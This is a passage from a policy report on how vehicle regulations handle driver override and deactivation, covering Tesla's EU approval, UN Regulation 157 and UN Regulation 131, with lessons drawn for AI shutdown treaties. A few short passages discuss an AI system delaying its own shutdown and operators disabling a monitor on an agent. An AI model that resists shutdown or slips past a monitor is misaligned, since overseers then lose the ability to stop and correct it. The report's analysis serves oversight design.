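The choice of verb also matters in a treaty. A requirement that the system "shall" meet, such as the 50-newton limit, applies in every relevant test. Where a result may not always be achievable, as with avoiding a collision, the wording is "shall aim to". "Shall be designed to" means that inspectors will mostly examine the design instead of measuring performance. A treaty that used "shall aim to" for shutdown would let a developer argue that a failed shutdown was still compliant.

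In the original text, the clauses on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself were largely blank and marked "reserved". Governments then began filling these gaps, and by April 2026 a 02 series of amendments was forthcoming. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objected to this expansion in its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It had long warned about hands-off use and system-initiated manoeuvres, and it believed Tesla's system went further than even the new amendments would allow.

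### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer a car on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 after more than eighteen months of testing. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and sensors check whether they are watching the road. According to the RDW, a driver who is persistently inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. The RDW also stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the European software differs from the American version.

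News reports disagreed about the legal basis for the approval, and heise's account is the better one. Its article *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reported that the RDW had relied on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology. The next steps the RDW listed, an application to the European Commission and a vote by member states, match the exemption procedure. Electrek (2026) placed the approval under Regulation 171, but Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system does not fully comply with that Regulation. Electrek also said that other EU countries would not have to recognise the approval automatically, whereas an ordinary approval under Regulation 171 would have bound every country that applies it.

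According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, Article 39 allows a manufacturer to sell technology that conflicts with existing requirements if it shows that the technology is at least as safe and protects the environment at least as well. Until the EU decides, the approval is provisional and valid only in the country that granted it and any others that choose to accept it. heise noted that the system in a Dutch Tesla would probably have to be switched off at the border. Ford had obtained Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving before Tesla used the same route.

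A public argument soon began over whether the system met the standard of equivalent safety. In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

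The authority, RDW, replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it had not relied on Tesla's figures alone. Its staff had done more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, and had checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test vehicles that had it with recent Teslas that did not. It said that since the approval, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The RDW had also told Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

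This is a lot of testing, but it leaves largely open whether drivers stay attentive. People driving test vehicles may supervise more carefully than owners on their hundredth commute. The later figure averages about 600 kilometres per car, which gives drivers little time to become complacent. The 24 million kilometres also can't reveal much about fatal crashes, since western European countries record only a handful of road deaths per billion kilometres driven. The RDW's wording became more cautious too. In April it described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, and in June as "at least as safe".

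Outsiders cannot settle the matter because much of the evidence is confidential. Popa reported that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed, and the RDW said commercial sensitivity limited what it could publish. AI developers would probably make the same request about shutdown tests. An agreement that expects one country to trust another's certificate should at least let the trusting country's inspectors read the safety file behind it.

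### How other countries responded

Four days after the Dutch announcement, a Tesla policy manager was urging Swedish authorities to approve the system, before regulators had reviewed any documentation, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Tesla also asked Estonia and Finland to recognise the Dutch approval.

Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval by 12 June. That day, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the other member states, asking them to demand evidence before doing the same (ETSC, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). In the letter, it cited two US investigations of the American version, one into cars running red lights. ETSC also argued that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology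 EU law already requires.

Speeding was the main obstacle. FSD Supervised let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed limits. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, published in September 2026, notes that Regulation 171 forbids a system to let the driver set a default margin above the detected limit. Drivers may still speed by pressing the accelerator, but they must decide to do so each time.

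In this part of the dispute, the driver had full control of the speed setting and could use it to make the car break the law. An AI clause that gives human commands priority over the system has the same weakness unless it also limits what people may command.

Tesla made several concessions. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that in November the RDW, the Dutch authority, approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the speed margin from 50 to 10 per cent. The margin now resets to zero whenever the car starts, and the system has been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had reportedly promised to vote in favour if Tesla changed the name and accepted the 10 per cent cap, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that later that month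 the RDW approved a requirement for drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Even a 10 per cent margin is hard to reconcile with a rule that bans default margins, so the system still appears to need its exemption.

By early December about a dozen EU countries had approved or recognised the system, including Italy but not Germany. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the responsible committee had not voted at two earlier meetings and that its next meeting had been moved from 1 to 15 December. Jakobi reported that the Commission expected further technical changes before any EU-wide approval, and that the national approvals would lapse after six months if the proposal failed.

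A yes vote would affect more than Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that under Article 40 of the same EU law, the Commission would then have to propose amendments to Regulation 171. An exemption granted by one authority to one manufacturer could thus become the basis for a rule that applies well outside Europe, after a closed committee meeting in which safety groups have no formal say. An AI agreement will need some exemption for new technology, because its tests will quickly become outdated. Its drafters could require a country that grants an exemption to publish its evidence before the other countries vote.

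## Automated lane keeping: when the system may resist the driver

Rules on driver assistance assume that a person is driving, but an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) does the driving itself on motorways and similar roads. The person behind the wheel may look at something else if national law allows. *UN Regulation No 157*, in force since 22 January 2021, was the first UN rule for approving such a system. According to its introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time".

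The introduction to the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), contains the same sentence, but the numbered paragraphs qualify it. An authority approves a vehicle that meets paragraphs 5 to 9 (paragraph 4.1), and laboratories take their pass and fail criteria only from paragraphs 5 to 7, so a car can't fail for not meeting the introduction. The numbered paragraphs require the system to ignore a weak or accidental turn of the wheel and allow it to ignore even a deliberate input that would cause a crash.

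### Steering, braking and accelerating

The Regulation uses "override" in the usual sense, with the system still active (2.13). The system's response depends on which control the driver uses and whether the driver is holding the wheel.

| Driver's input | Not holding the wheel | Holding the wheel | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering above a threshold | (not possible) | System yields and switches off | 6.3.1, 6.2.5.1 |
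| Braking harder than the system | Car slows and asks the driver to take over | System yields and switches off | 6.3.2, 6.3.4, 6.2.5.1 |
| Accelerating | Car may speed up, and asks the driver to take over | If the system yields, it switches off | 6.3.3, 6.3.4, 6.2.5.1 |
| Using the indicator | Car asks the driver to take over | Car asks the driver to take over | 6.3.5 |

The brake is the driver's most dependable control because it works wherever the driver is looking. But braking alone does not switch the system off, because otherwise a driver with both hands on a phone could touch the pedal and leave the car with nobody steering. Paragraph 6.2.4 also requires the off switch to be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a long press or a double press. The manufacturer must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system is switched off, for example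 by putting the switch on the wheel.

The accelerator is a weaker override. Pressing it "may" override the system but must not make the system break the Regulation's other requirements. A driver who wants to go faster than the system allows has to take over the driving first.

The Regulation has no steering equivalent of the 50-newton limit on driver assistance. Paragraph 6.3.1 requires a "reasonable threshold" that combines force and duration and varies with the driver's attentiveness. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road, checking the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task (6.3.1.1). The text doesn't specify which way the threshold should move, but the sensible reading is that an inattentive driver has to push harder or longer. Somebody who looks up from a film and grabs the wheel in alarm might then meet extra resistance until the camera registers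 where they are looking.

This is a reasonable way to stop a sleeping driver from steering the car by accident. It also means that the force a driver needs to override the system depends on the system's assessment of the driver, and the Regulation sets no upper limit on that force.

### When the car may ignore the driver

Paragraph 6.3.6 goes further by making an exception to the rules on steering, braking and accelerating. The effect of an input on any control "may be reduced or suppressed" if the system has detected an imminent collision risk caused by that input. For example, if a driver steers towards a motorcycle in the next lane, the system is allowed to reduce or block the steering input.

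The Regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision (2.6). At 130 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 130 metres to stop, so a stationary obstacle closer than that would pose an imminent risk. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds.

The driver may also be unable to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends when the risk has gone or when the driver deactivates the system (5.3.3), but paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows the manufacturer to delay deactivation until the risk has gone. A looser exception covers severe failures of the vehicle or the system, when the car may use "different strategies" for both override and deactivation (6.3.7 and 6.2.5.4). The manufacturer declares those strategies and the technical service assesses them.

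The argument for suppression is that the system is responsible for the driving at that moment. It must avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, and it could not do so if it had to obey a startled driver. The objection is that the system decides whether the exception applies. If its sensors falsely detect a motorcycle, it may block a driver who is swerving around debris that the sensors missed. The driver might not know why, because the list of warnings in paragraph 6.4.1 includes emergency manoeuvres but not suppressed inputs.

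Even so, the exception is fairly narrow. It covers only a danger that the driver's own input creates, and in traffic such a danger usually passes within seconds. A similar exception in an AI treaty could easily apply so often that the shutdown rule had little effect. If an AI system could delay a shutdown whenever it predicted that stopping would cause harm, the system under suspicion would decide whether the order to stop it was justified. Drafters who need an exception, say for a system that runs hospital equipment, could define the danger in terms that an outsider can measure and set a maximum delay, which Regulation 157 lacks.

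### From transition demand to standstill

When an ALKS can no longer continue, it has to return control to a driver who may not be watching. The Regulation sets out the steps of this handover in order.

1. The system issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take back control. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing (5.4.2.1). For a surprise, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.
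2. The car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and turns off any film or game on its built-in screens. It continues to drive.
3. Within four seconds the warning must escalate, and must include a signal the driver can feel unless the car is at a standstill (5.4.3.2 and 6.4.1).
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its own procedure for reaching a safe state. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand, unless there is a severe failure (5.4.4.1).
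5. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane (5.5.1 and 5.5.2).
6. At a standstill the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, the car does not move again without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again (5.5.4 and 5.5.5).

The driver can end the sequence by taking hold of the wheel and paying attention. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds, then needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s².

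BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, also describes the ten seconds as the minimum time the system must keep driving. The Regulation sets no general maximum. Having only a minimum makes sense when the danger is that a machine hands over too abruptly to an unprepared person. In an AI shutdown clause, the danger is usually that a system keeps running after a person has told it to stop, so the clause needs to limit how long the system can continue.

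A driver who becomes unavailable also triggers the sequence. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt (6.1.2). To detect a sleeping driver, it must look for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, each within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, followed by a transition demand after at most 15 seconds (6.1.3.1). With the ten-second minimum added, a sleeping driver could travel for about 55 seconds before the car began to stop. Regulation 171 allows 18 seconds with eyes off the road, but it covers systems that the driver is supposed to supervise.

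The whole procedure depends on having somebody in the driver's seat. The UN's 2026 rules cover vehicles without a driver.

### Testing an override that has no fixed number

Approval under Regulation 157 combines an audit, track tests and a drive on public roads.

In the audit (Annex 4), the manufacturer explains its safety concept and documents how the system identifies an attentive driver and how attentiveness changes the steering threshold. The authority spot-checks selected hazards. It must also arrange tests that include a driver overriding the system, and it must simulate a fault in at least one unit, though it does not test several simultaneous failures.

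In the Annex 5 track tests, the laboratory tests whether the car stays in its lane and avoids obstacles, and the authority chooses the speeds, curves and targets. A separate list of checks covers overriding by steering, braking and accelerating, protection against accidental use of the off switch, and the transition demand, but it does not include suppression of the driver's input.

The public-road test (Annex 6) comes last. It must include driver intervention through the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake in each case. The test must cover all the mandatory scenarios and last at least five hours in heavy congestion, plus ten hours in free-flowing traffic if the system can operate there. Alternatively, testing may end after 16 hours in total. The car must be free of faults, so evidence on how a driver can override a failing system must come from track tests and the manufacturer's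 file.

Because the authority can vary the tests, it is harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to pass one fixed procedure. But the results are also harder to compare, because two laboratories may disagree about whether a threshold is "reasonable". The approval form sent to other countries describes how the driver can override the system and how the car determines whether the driver is attentive. It comes with a list of the documents in the approval file, which are available on request. A foreign inspector would need some of those documents to find out how much force a driver must use to override the system, and why.

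### A log of overrides and refusals

Every approved car must have a *data storage system for automated driving*, which records interactions between the driver and the system. The driver cannot activate the ALKS unless the recorder is working (6.2.3).

The events it must log under paragraph 8.2.1 include each activation, each deactivation (and whether the driver used the off switch or one of the driving controls), each transition demand and its cause, and each minimum risk manoeuvre. "Reduction or suppression of driver input" has its own entry. Each record includes the date, a time accurate to within one second, and enough information to identify the software version then in use.

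Investigators must be able to read the data through a standard port, even after a serious crash or a loss of power. The manufacturer must protect the records against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A possible capacity, given in a footnote, is 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. National law governs who may see the data.

The log can show who was driving when a car crashed, which matters a great deal for insurance and prosecution. It is less useful for judging whether the system should have suppressed the driver's input. The required entries do not include the force on the wheel or what the sensors detected, so an investigator may learn when the system suppressed an input without learning whether the danger was real. They also omit steering attempts that fell below the override threshold. A shutdown log for AI should include failed attempts, because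 inspectors would most want to examine those.

### Who pressed for what

Much of the negotiation concerned how to interpret a driver's actions. In January 2019 the carmakers' association OICA and CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts suppliers, submitted a table of criteria for deciding when those actions show that the driver is controlling the vehicle and intends to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS manual control matrix (version 3)* (2019) summarises the table. They followed it in April with a paper on activation, deactivation and driver input, and in July with examples of how the system should react to different inputs, according to the 2019 papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

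Germany had drafted consolidated versions of the whole Regulation, and on 31 July its transport ministry submitted a separate paper on deactivation. Japan proposed requirements for low-speed systems in April and a section on the data recorder in December. Canada commented on self-certification, which it uses domestically. Canada and the UK also proposed draft wording on sensor range for both the 1958 and the 1998 Agreement, presumably so that countries outside the type-approval system could use the same rule.

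The adopted text treats holding the wheel as a sign of control, much as the industry table sorted drivers' actions by control and intention. This similarity is only weak evidence that industry supplied the wording, because governments were drafting text on the same points.

In 2020 the work moved towards testing. That year's papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include several drafts of test procedures by France and Germany, a Japanese paper on time stamps for the recorder, and Canadian comments on the picture used to show driver availability.

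The UK wanted the car to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk or emergency manoeuvre instead of stopping where it was. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, ran out of time to review the proposal in March 2020 and postponed it to September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for additional requirements to the ALKS Regulation*, 2020). At the same session, GRVA considered further amendments from OICA and adopted the draft regulation for a final vote in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ALKS*, 2020).

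### Higher speeds and lane changes

The original Regulation covered only passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to motorway traffic jams. Before it entered into force, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* reports that most of the European governments that spoke in September 2020 were rather supportive, as were China and South Korea. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was revising its traffic rules based on the 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither change. OICA asked for heavy vehicles to be included.

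GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK's expert presented the amendments to GRVA in January 2022 and that they took effect on 4 January 2023 as the 01 series. They allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes. An earlier amendment had extended the Regulation to buses and lorries, but only cars and vans may make ordinary lane changes. Under a condition based on the British idea from 2020, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre (5.2.3.1). Stopping in the fast lane is a poor fallback when other drivers are approaching at 130 km/h.

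Until September 2027, countries must keep accepting approvals issued under the original version before September 2023. So for several years, two cars with valid certificates under the same Regulation may handle an unresponsive driver quite differently.

The higher speed limit also made approvals depend more on national law. The Regulation sets its own minimum distances to the vehicle in front for speeds up to 60 km/h, but above that speed the system must keep the distance that the country of operation requires (5.2.3.3).

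### Britain accepts the certificate, then reviews it

Paragraph 5.1.2 requires an active system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. A Dutch authority can measure how a car brakes but may know little about British traffic law. The approval form therefore includes a table where the manufacturer declares the countries in which the system "had been assessed to comply with local traffic rules", with space for restrictions. A certificate that is valid everywhere may thus cover a system whose compliance with traffic rules has been assessed for only a few countries.

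The UK must recognise approvals under Regulation 157. It also has its own law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the transport secretary keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. Listed vehicles fall under insurance rules designed to compensate crash victims quickly. To be listed, a vehicle must have a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it.

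The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020) asked for evidence on whether approved systems would meet this definition and obey British traffic rules. It also asked how to protect drivers from unfair prosecution if the car stopped in its lane without their input. A manoeuvre that the UN Regulation required could therefore have put the driver in breach of domestic law.

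The approval authority now reviews each vehicle before listing. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, a vehicle with a Regulation 157 approval that covers the UK should qualify, but the government decides case by case. The agency checks, among other things, that:

- the documents contain adequate evidence that the vehicle can comply with traffic rules in Great Britain;
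- the manufacturer has validated the system sufficiently there;
- nothing suggests a conflict with the agency's own interpretations of the Regulation;
- the manufacturer has explained how to download the recorder's data and how long the data last.

If the manufacturer plans to add the system to cars already on the road through a software update, it must also explain how it will get the owners' consent and tell them to inform their insurers.

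The agency describes the review as "without prejudice" to the UK's duty of mutual recognition. This is defensible, because the UN approval concerns the vehicle's design, while the list determines how domestic insurance law treats it. A car that failed the review would presumably remain approved for sale, but British law would not class it as self-driving. That difference may seem small to a manufacturer, because an unlisted car loses much of what makes the system worth buying.

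The check on interpretations is harder to reconcile with mutual recognition than the check on traffic rules. Britain knows its own traffic law best, but the Regulation is a shared text, and if every country applied its own reading, one approval would no longer be enough to sell a vehicle in many countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on the Regulation was discussing a common interpretation document in September 2022. Such a document would be a better place to settle these differences.

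An AI agreement would face the same division. A foreign certificate could reasonably establish that a shutdown mechanism works within a stated time, but not who may order a shutdown under British law or who pays if the order was a mistake. Drafters could require each certificate to name the countries whose law the assessor has considered, and let other countries review the legal questions under their own law without repeating the technical tests.

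## Emergency braking: when an off switch makes people less safe

Rules on steering and lane keeping mostly protect the driver's power to take over, but in 2022 regulators agreed to limit how long drivers of trucks and buses can switch off automatic emergency braking. Rear-end crashes involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people in six European countries between 2016 and 2018, according to IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131 for Advanced Emergency Braking* (2022). In more than half of the crashes, the heavy vehicle hit a vehicle that was stationary or had just stopped. A truck driver who turns off the system therefore also endangers people at the back of a traffic jam, who have no say in the decision.

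### How the system brakes, and how a driver stops it

An advanced emergency braking system (AEBS) measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by that speed gives the *time to collision*. A truck travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary car 40 metres ahead has 1.8 seconds left.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) divides the braking system's response into two phases. In the collision warning phase, the system alerts the driver with at least two of sound, light and a signal the driver can feel. In the emergency braking phase, it commands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme* (Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues, 2020), a BASt study of truck systems, reports that the UN's Regulation No. 131 had the same technical requirements. On heavy trucks with air brakes, the warning had to come 1.4 seconds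 before the braking.

Automatic emergency braking systems brake late on purpose, because earlier braking would often catch a driver who was about to change lanes. According to BASt's researchers, a truck can no longer realistically steer around an obstacle once it is 1.8 seconds from impact. Seiniger (2021) writes in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* that systems typically brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash, and that the driver can always override them because the calculation may be wrong.

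The 2012 rules dealt with override and deactivation separately:

- Override: the driver had to be able to interrupt the braking with any "positive action" that showed awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. The manufacturer gave the laboratory a list of these actions.
- Deactivation: manufacturers could fit an off switch but did not have to. If they did, a warning light had to stay on while the system was off, and the system had to come back at the next ignition cycle.

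UN Regulation No. 152, the equivalent for cars, also lets the driver override automatic braking at any time by steering or flooring the accelerator. *40 countries agree cars must have automatic braking*, a news report on the Kids and Cars site, suggests that the drafters stated this explicitly because they did not want to seem to put artificial intelligence above people.

Having the system turn back on at the next engine start is a weak default for a long-distance truck, because the driver may switch it off at the depot and not restart the engine for hours. Regulators had accepted the off switch because around 2010 they had little experience of these systems on the road and feared that false alarms would turn drivers against the technology. Seiniger and colleagues give the same reason for the modest performance requirement. A heavy truck approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h had to slow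 by only 20 km/h, so it could pass the test and still hit the car at 60 km/h.

### How often drivers switched it off

According to ETSC (2022), German investigations of crashes in which the driver of a new lorry had switched off emergency braking prompted the revision of the UN rules. ETSC added that lorry drivers "apparently regularly" switch it off so they can drive closer to the vehicle in front.

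BASt had much less evidence. It had no reliable figures on deactivation because it had no legal means of obtaining them. It cited one published case, from a study of truck crashes on motorways in Lower Saxony, in which the system was probably off. Deactivation is therefore a plausible cause of some deaths, but nobody has shown how many.

Seiniger and colleagues describe two reasons a driver might switch the system off. Some drivers may misunderstand what it does. Others close up on the truck ahead to gain speed in its slipstream before overtaking, and automatic braking gets in their way. After truck tests in which warnings came only when the situation called for them, the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC concluded in *Lkw-Sicherheit* that drivers were unlikely to switch the systems off. This is reassuring about drivers who find false alarms annoying, but it does not cover those who switch off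 a correct warning because they want to tailgate.

A driver thrown forward or startled by the warning might also cancel the braking by accidentally stamping on the accelerator, which the system would treat as a deliberate override. BASt's researchers treated this as a conjecture to check against the literature and crash records, and Germany later asked for rules to prevent unintended deactivation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

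Another explanation for the crashes is that the systems were on but too weak. *In-depth Analyse schwerer Unfälle mit schweren Lkw*, by Trabert, Shevchenko and colleagues, is a study of severe truck crashes from UDV, the German insurers' accident research unit. BASt cites it as one of two studies that found a strikingly high share of collisions with stationary vehicles among crashes caused by vehicles with emergency braking. A rule that lets a truck hit a queue at 60 km/h would produce that pattern even if no driver switched the system off.

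Even so, the systems seem to have prevented many crashes. *Einfluss von Notbremssystemen auf die Entwicklung von Lkw-Auffahrunfällen auf Bundesautobahnen* (Straßgütl and Sander, 2021) used official data on motorway crashes caused by German-registered trucks and buses from 2009 to 2018. It compared the change in rear-end crashes among vehicles certain to have the system with the change in three groups that the requirement did not affect. Emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 37 per cent, a statistically significant result. This figure probably overstates the effect of the first stage of the EU rules, because some of the trucks had better systems than the law required. The data also include any drivers who had switched the system off, so the figure cannot show how many more crashes a ban on switching off would prevent.

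### The German proposal and the problem of false braking

In 2017 Germany proposed that drivers be able to switch off emergency braking only below 30 km/h, and that it turn back on automatically above that speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN working party on brakes reacted positively. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA replied that, with the technology then available, some situations justified deactivation at any speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper.

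In one such situation, a snow plough mounted on the front of a truck can block the sensor. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2018) reports that Germany proposed requiring the system to detect a blocked sensor and stay off in that case. It also summarises a different compromise from OICA, under which the system would turn back on after 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 km/h.

Nordic experts raised the more serious objection that the system might brake when there was no danger. A truck that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Germany wanted to remove the off switch where speeds are highest, but a switch that works at any speed protects against a faulty system.

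To test how real this danger was, BASt rented a Mercedes-Benz truck with one of the most advanced systems on the market and drove it about 1,300 kilometres, mostly on motorways near Cologne. The system gave five warnings: two for vehicles ahead, two for an object beside the road and one for an object on it. It never braked by mistake, and the researchers found no false warnings on the motorway outside roadworks. They recommended allowing deactivation only where the system is likely to misread its surroundings, and suggested using a speed threshold to identify such places.

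This was a small test, as the researchers acknowledged. Using another manufacturer's data from 261 vehicles, they estimated that a system brakes fully about once for every ten warnings. At that rate, it is unsurprising that the test recorded five warnings and no full braking. They estimated that reliable figures on false braking would require well over 10,000 kilometres of driving. The German transport ministry (BMDV) nevertheless presented the result in *emergency braking systems* as one of the study's main findings, and brought some of the research to the UN negotiations.

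In September 2018 Germany returned with a broader proposal that also covered performance, warnings and overrides. Its expert argued that these changes would reduce the risk of false braking. Sweden and Japan still had reservations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An expert group led by Germany and Japan then worked on the text.

By January 2022 the objections had partly shifted to cost and capability. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*, the Czech expert welcomed the safety benefit but said the requirements matched the current technology of only a few truck makers. He said smaller manufacturers did not work closely enough with the big suppliers. The working party on automated vehicles sent the text to a vote that June.

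Germany was also planning to regulate drivers. ADAC's *Notbremsassistenten in Lkw und Bussen* (2021) describes a proposed change to national traffic law that would forbid drivers of vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to switch the system off above 30 km/h. A country that must accept foreign trucks with an off switch can still try to control when drivers use it, though police would struggle to see whether a passing driver had obeyed.

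### What the 02 series adopted

The resulting 02 series of amendments to Regulation 131 includes the 15 minutes from the industry's proposal but not its 70 km/h condition. The table compares the options.

| Rule or proposal | When the driver may switch off | When the system returns |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 347/2012 | At any speed, if there is a switch | At the next ignition cycle |
| Germany, 2017 | Below 30 km/h | Above 30 km/h |
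| OICA, 2018 | At any speed | After 15 minutes of continuous driving above 70 km/h |
| 02 series, 2022 | At any speed, with at least two deliberate actions | Within 15 minutes, or at the next engine start |

CLEPA's *UN to strengthen and extend use of Advanced Emergency Braking System*, a summary of the UN's announcement, expected the system to be on "almost permanently" in practice. That depends on drivers not bothering to switch it off again. At 80 km/h a truck covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes, and UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) sets no limit on how often the driver may repeat the two actions (5.4.1.4). The rule therefore works well when drivers forget to switch the system back on, but less well when they are determined to tailgate.

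The special cases that had held up the negotiations each got their own paragraph:

- A damaged sensor: the driver may use a longer procedure to keep the system off, for instance one with three separate actions, but only after the vehicle has stood still for at least two minutes with the master switch on (5.4.1.5).
- A snow plough or similar equipment: a workshop may disable the system for longer, but the driver must not have access to the means of doing so (5.4.3).
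- Towing, off-road driving or a vehicle wash: the system may switch itself off, and must return as soon as the conditions end. The manufacturer has to list the conditions for the laboratory (5.4.2).

The amendments narrowed deactivation but strengthened override. The 2012 rules required a way for the driver to interrupt the braking, but in most cases left it to the manufacturer whether the driver could also interrupt the warning. The Spanish text of the 02 series requires "adequate and reliable" means of interrupting both. The driver's action must still show awareness of the emergency, but using the indicator is no longer listed as an example, and a swerve must now be sharp enough to avoid the collision (5.3.2). Lane-keeping systems are allowed to suppress a dangerous input, but the override paragraphs contain no similar exception, so a driver who deliberately floors the accelerator overrides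 the braking system even if the system is right.

Performance had to improve too, because there is little point in forcing drivers to keep a weak system on. On a dry, level road, a heavy truck without a trailer must now avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 70 km/h. At 80 km/h, it must slow to 28 km/h or less before any impact. According to the introduction to the Regulation, false warnings and braking must not be so common that they encourage drivers to turn the system off. The new requirements have applied under UN rules to new vehicle types since September 2025 and will apply to all new vehicles from September 2028, according to BMDV.

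Even the phrase "the next engine start" had to be clarified. An engine with a stop-start function restarts at every red light, so the Regulation excludes automatic restarts. In 2022, experts from Germany, France and OICA proposed clarifications to the reinstatement rule (GlobalAutoRegs). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2025) lists a further supplement to the older 01 series, which covers the system's status after a start.

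### False braking in cars

False braking has since become a concern with cars. In September 2025 France told the UN working party that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports, and drew lessons from a fatal crash in Paris. OICA replied that pressing the accelerator suppresses unwanted braking. It also pointed out that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability*.

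The number of reports does not show how many were actual cases of false braking, or how often false braking occurs per kilometre. But OICA's reply shows how much the system depends on a working override. A driver has perhaps a second to realise the car is wrong and press the accelerator, against most people's instinct when a car behaves strangely. A new expert group is to study how to avoid false activation in cars and deliver a revised Regulation 152 by September 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*).

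### Stating what the override is for

The EU treats *intelligent speed assistance*, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit, more leniently. Under Regulation 2021/1958, the driver can override it with the accelerator pedal, and it switches back on each time the vehicle starts. Both it and emergency braking in cars come under *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). A looser default than the one for trucks is easier to defend here, because a driver who ignores the speed assistant can still read the signs and may still get a fine, while a driver who has not noticed a stationary queue has no such backup.

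The closest AI equivalent of the emergency brake is a monitor that watches an agent and raises the alarm, like the one OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. A treaty clause requiring that people be able to switch off "any AI system" would cover the monitor as well as the agent. An operator tired of false alarms could then disable the monitor, leave the agent running and still comply.

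A better clause would state the purpose of the override, such as correcting a false alarm, and require the operator to identify the alarm. It would limit who may disable the monitor and for how long. Unlike Regulation 131, it would count repeated deactivations towards that limit. The monitor should come back on automatically after a fixed time, but an agent that somebody has shut down should stay off until an authorised person restarts it. Drafters would also have to define "restart", because a server can relaunch an agent automatically after a crash, much as some car engines restart themselves at a red light.

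## The 2026 UN rules for vehicles without a driver

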